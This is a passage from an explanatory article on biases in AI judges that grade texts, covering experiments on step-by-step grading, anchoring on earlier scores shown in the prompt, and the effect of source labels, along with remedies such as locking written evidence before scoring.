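Accumulating false alarms were mainly a problem for the weaker judges. DeepSeek's V4-Flash passed only about 18% of the sound solutions, while Fable 5 passed 96.7%. On ten-step solutions, a judge with Fable 5's pass rate would wrongly object to only about 0.3% of the steps.

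Yeadon and colleagues point out that this condition changes several things at once. The judge can't see later steps that may help it understand an earlier one, it makes a separate decision about each step, and it is told to assume that someone has already checked the earlier steps. The lower score therefore doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the answer. A fairer comparison would have judges assess the steps one at a time, with and without the rest of the solution in view.

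### Earlier scores in an AI judge's prompt

AI judges can also see earlier marks. When a system repeatedly revises and regrades a text, the last score may remain in the judge's prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of earlier scores on eight models, using 20 fixed texts that included summaries, creative writing, code reviews and factual answers. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt labelled the text a revision and included an attempt number and a random earlier score below 4.

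Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. Scores for code reviews fell least, by an average of 0.05, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. That would fit Laming's suggestion about uncertain examiners if code gives a judge more to check, but the results for code varied a lot between models.

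A judge may reasonably treat an earlier score as evidence, because nobody told it that the number was random. It may also react mainly to being told that the text had already failed, rather than to the number itself. When GPT-4.1 graded one piece of creative writing, its score fell by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But when it graded a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised its new score by about 0.27, which looks more like ordinary numerical anchoring. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the prompt with the score also contained the attempt number and no condition used an earlier score above the pass mark.

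Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on the summary. With the ordinary prompt, the earlier score and accompanying details lowered GPT-4.1's mark by 0.43. The mark fell by 0.46 when the model was told to disregard them, and by 0.63 when it was told to analyse each criterion before scoring. The instruction to disregard them stopped the size of the earlier score from affecting the mark, but didn't prevent the drop.

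The warning worked better on a different task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. A wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% with or without the label.

Warnings haven't reliably worked on people either. Meadows and Billington review research on contrast effects, in which an average essay gets a lower mark after a run of good ones than after a run of poor ones. In a 1983 experiment by Hughes and colleagues, markers who had been told about the effect showed it about as strongly as those who hadn't. Sorting the essays into rough categories before giving final grades didn't help. Leaving an earlier score out of the prompt is simpler and safer than asking a judge to ignore it.

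### Labels and locked evidence

Labels about where a text came from can have a similar influence. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple had five small language models compare pairs of summaries. In the main tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model with the same content, so neither deserved to win. The labels attributed summaries to either a language model or an older, extractive system, which copies sentences from the source. They didn't indicate which summary people preferred.

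The researchers first showed the labels the wrong way round, then revealed the correct ones and let the judge reconsider. They compared three procedures:

| Procedure | Verdicts that changed after the reveal |
|---|---|
| Choose directly and explain briefly | 76–85% |
| Consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then choose | 76–82% |
| Write notes on each criterion with quotations, lock them, then score from the notes alone | 5–22% |

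Naming the criteria made almost no difference. Locking the evidence, which kept the judge from rewriting its reasons to fit the new label, made a large difference. The procedure resembles the forensic analyst's written record in this respect, but the judge could already see the label when it wrote its notes.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and, unlike Yeadon and colleagues, had no control in which the judge reconsidered without new information. Some verdicts may have changed only because the judge was asked again. This seems quite possible for the judges that chose directly, since misleading labels had hardly moved their first verdicts in the expected direction.

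Locking the evidence also made judges declare more ties. Without labels, they called 82% to 94% of these pairs a tie, while judges that chose directly almost never did. A tie was the right verdict here, and a judge that gives it has little reason to change it when the labels change. A judge of worked solutions can't rely on ties, because it has to decide whether a particular line is sound.

The procedure could still be adapted to worked solutions. With the last line hidden, a judge of Solution C would first write down what "12 ÷ 3" is supposed to calculate and which words in the problem justify it, and would then have to grade from that note. If the note said that the problem specifies a third of the whole class, the judge would have less room to excuse the step after seeing the 4. But holding the judge to its note would only preserve the mistake if it had already worked out the 4 and written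 a generous note.
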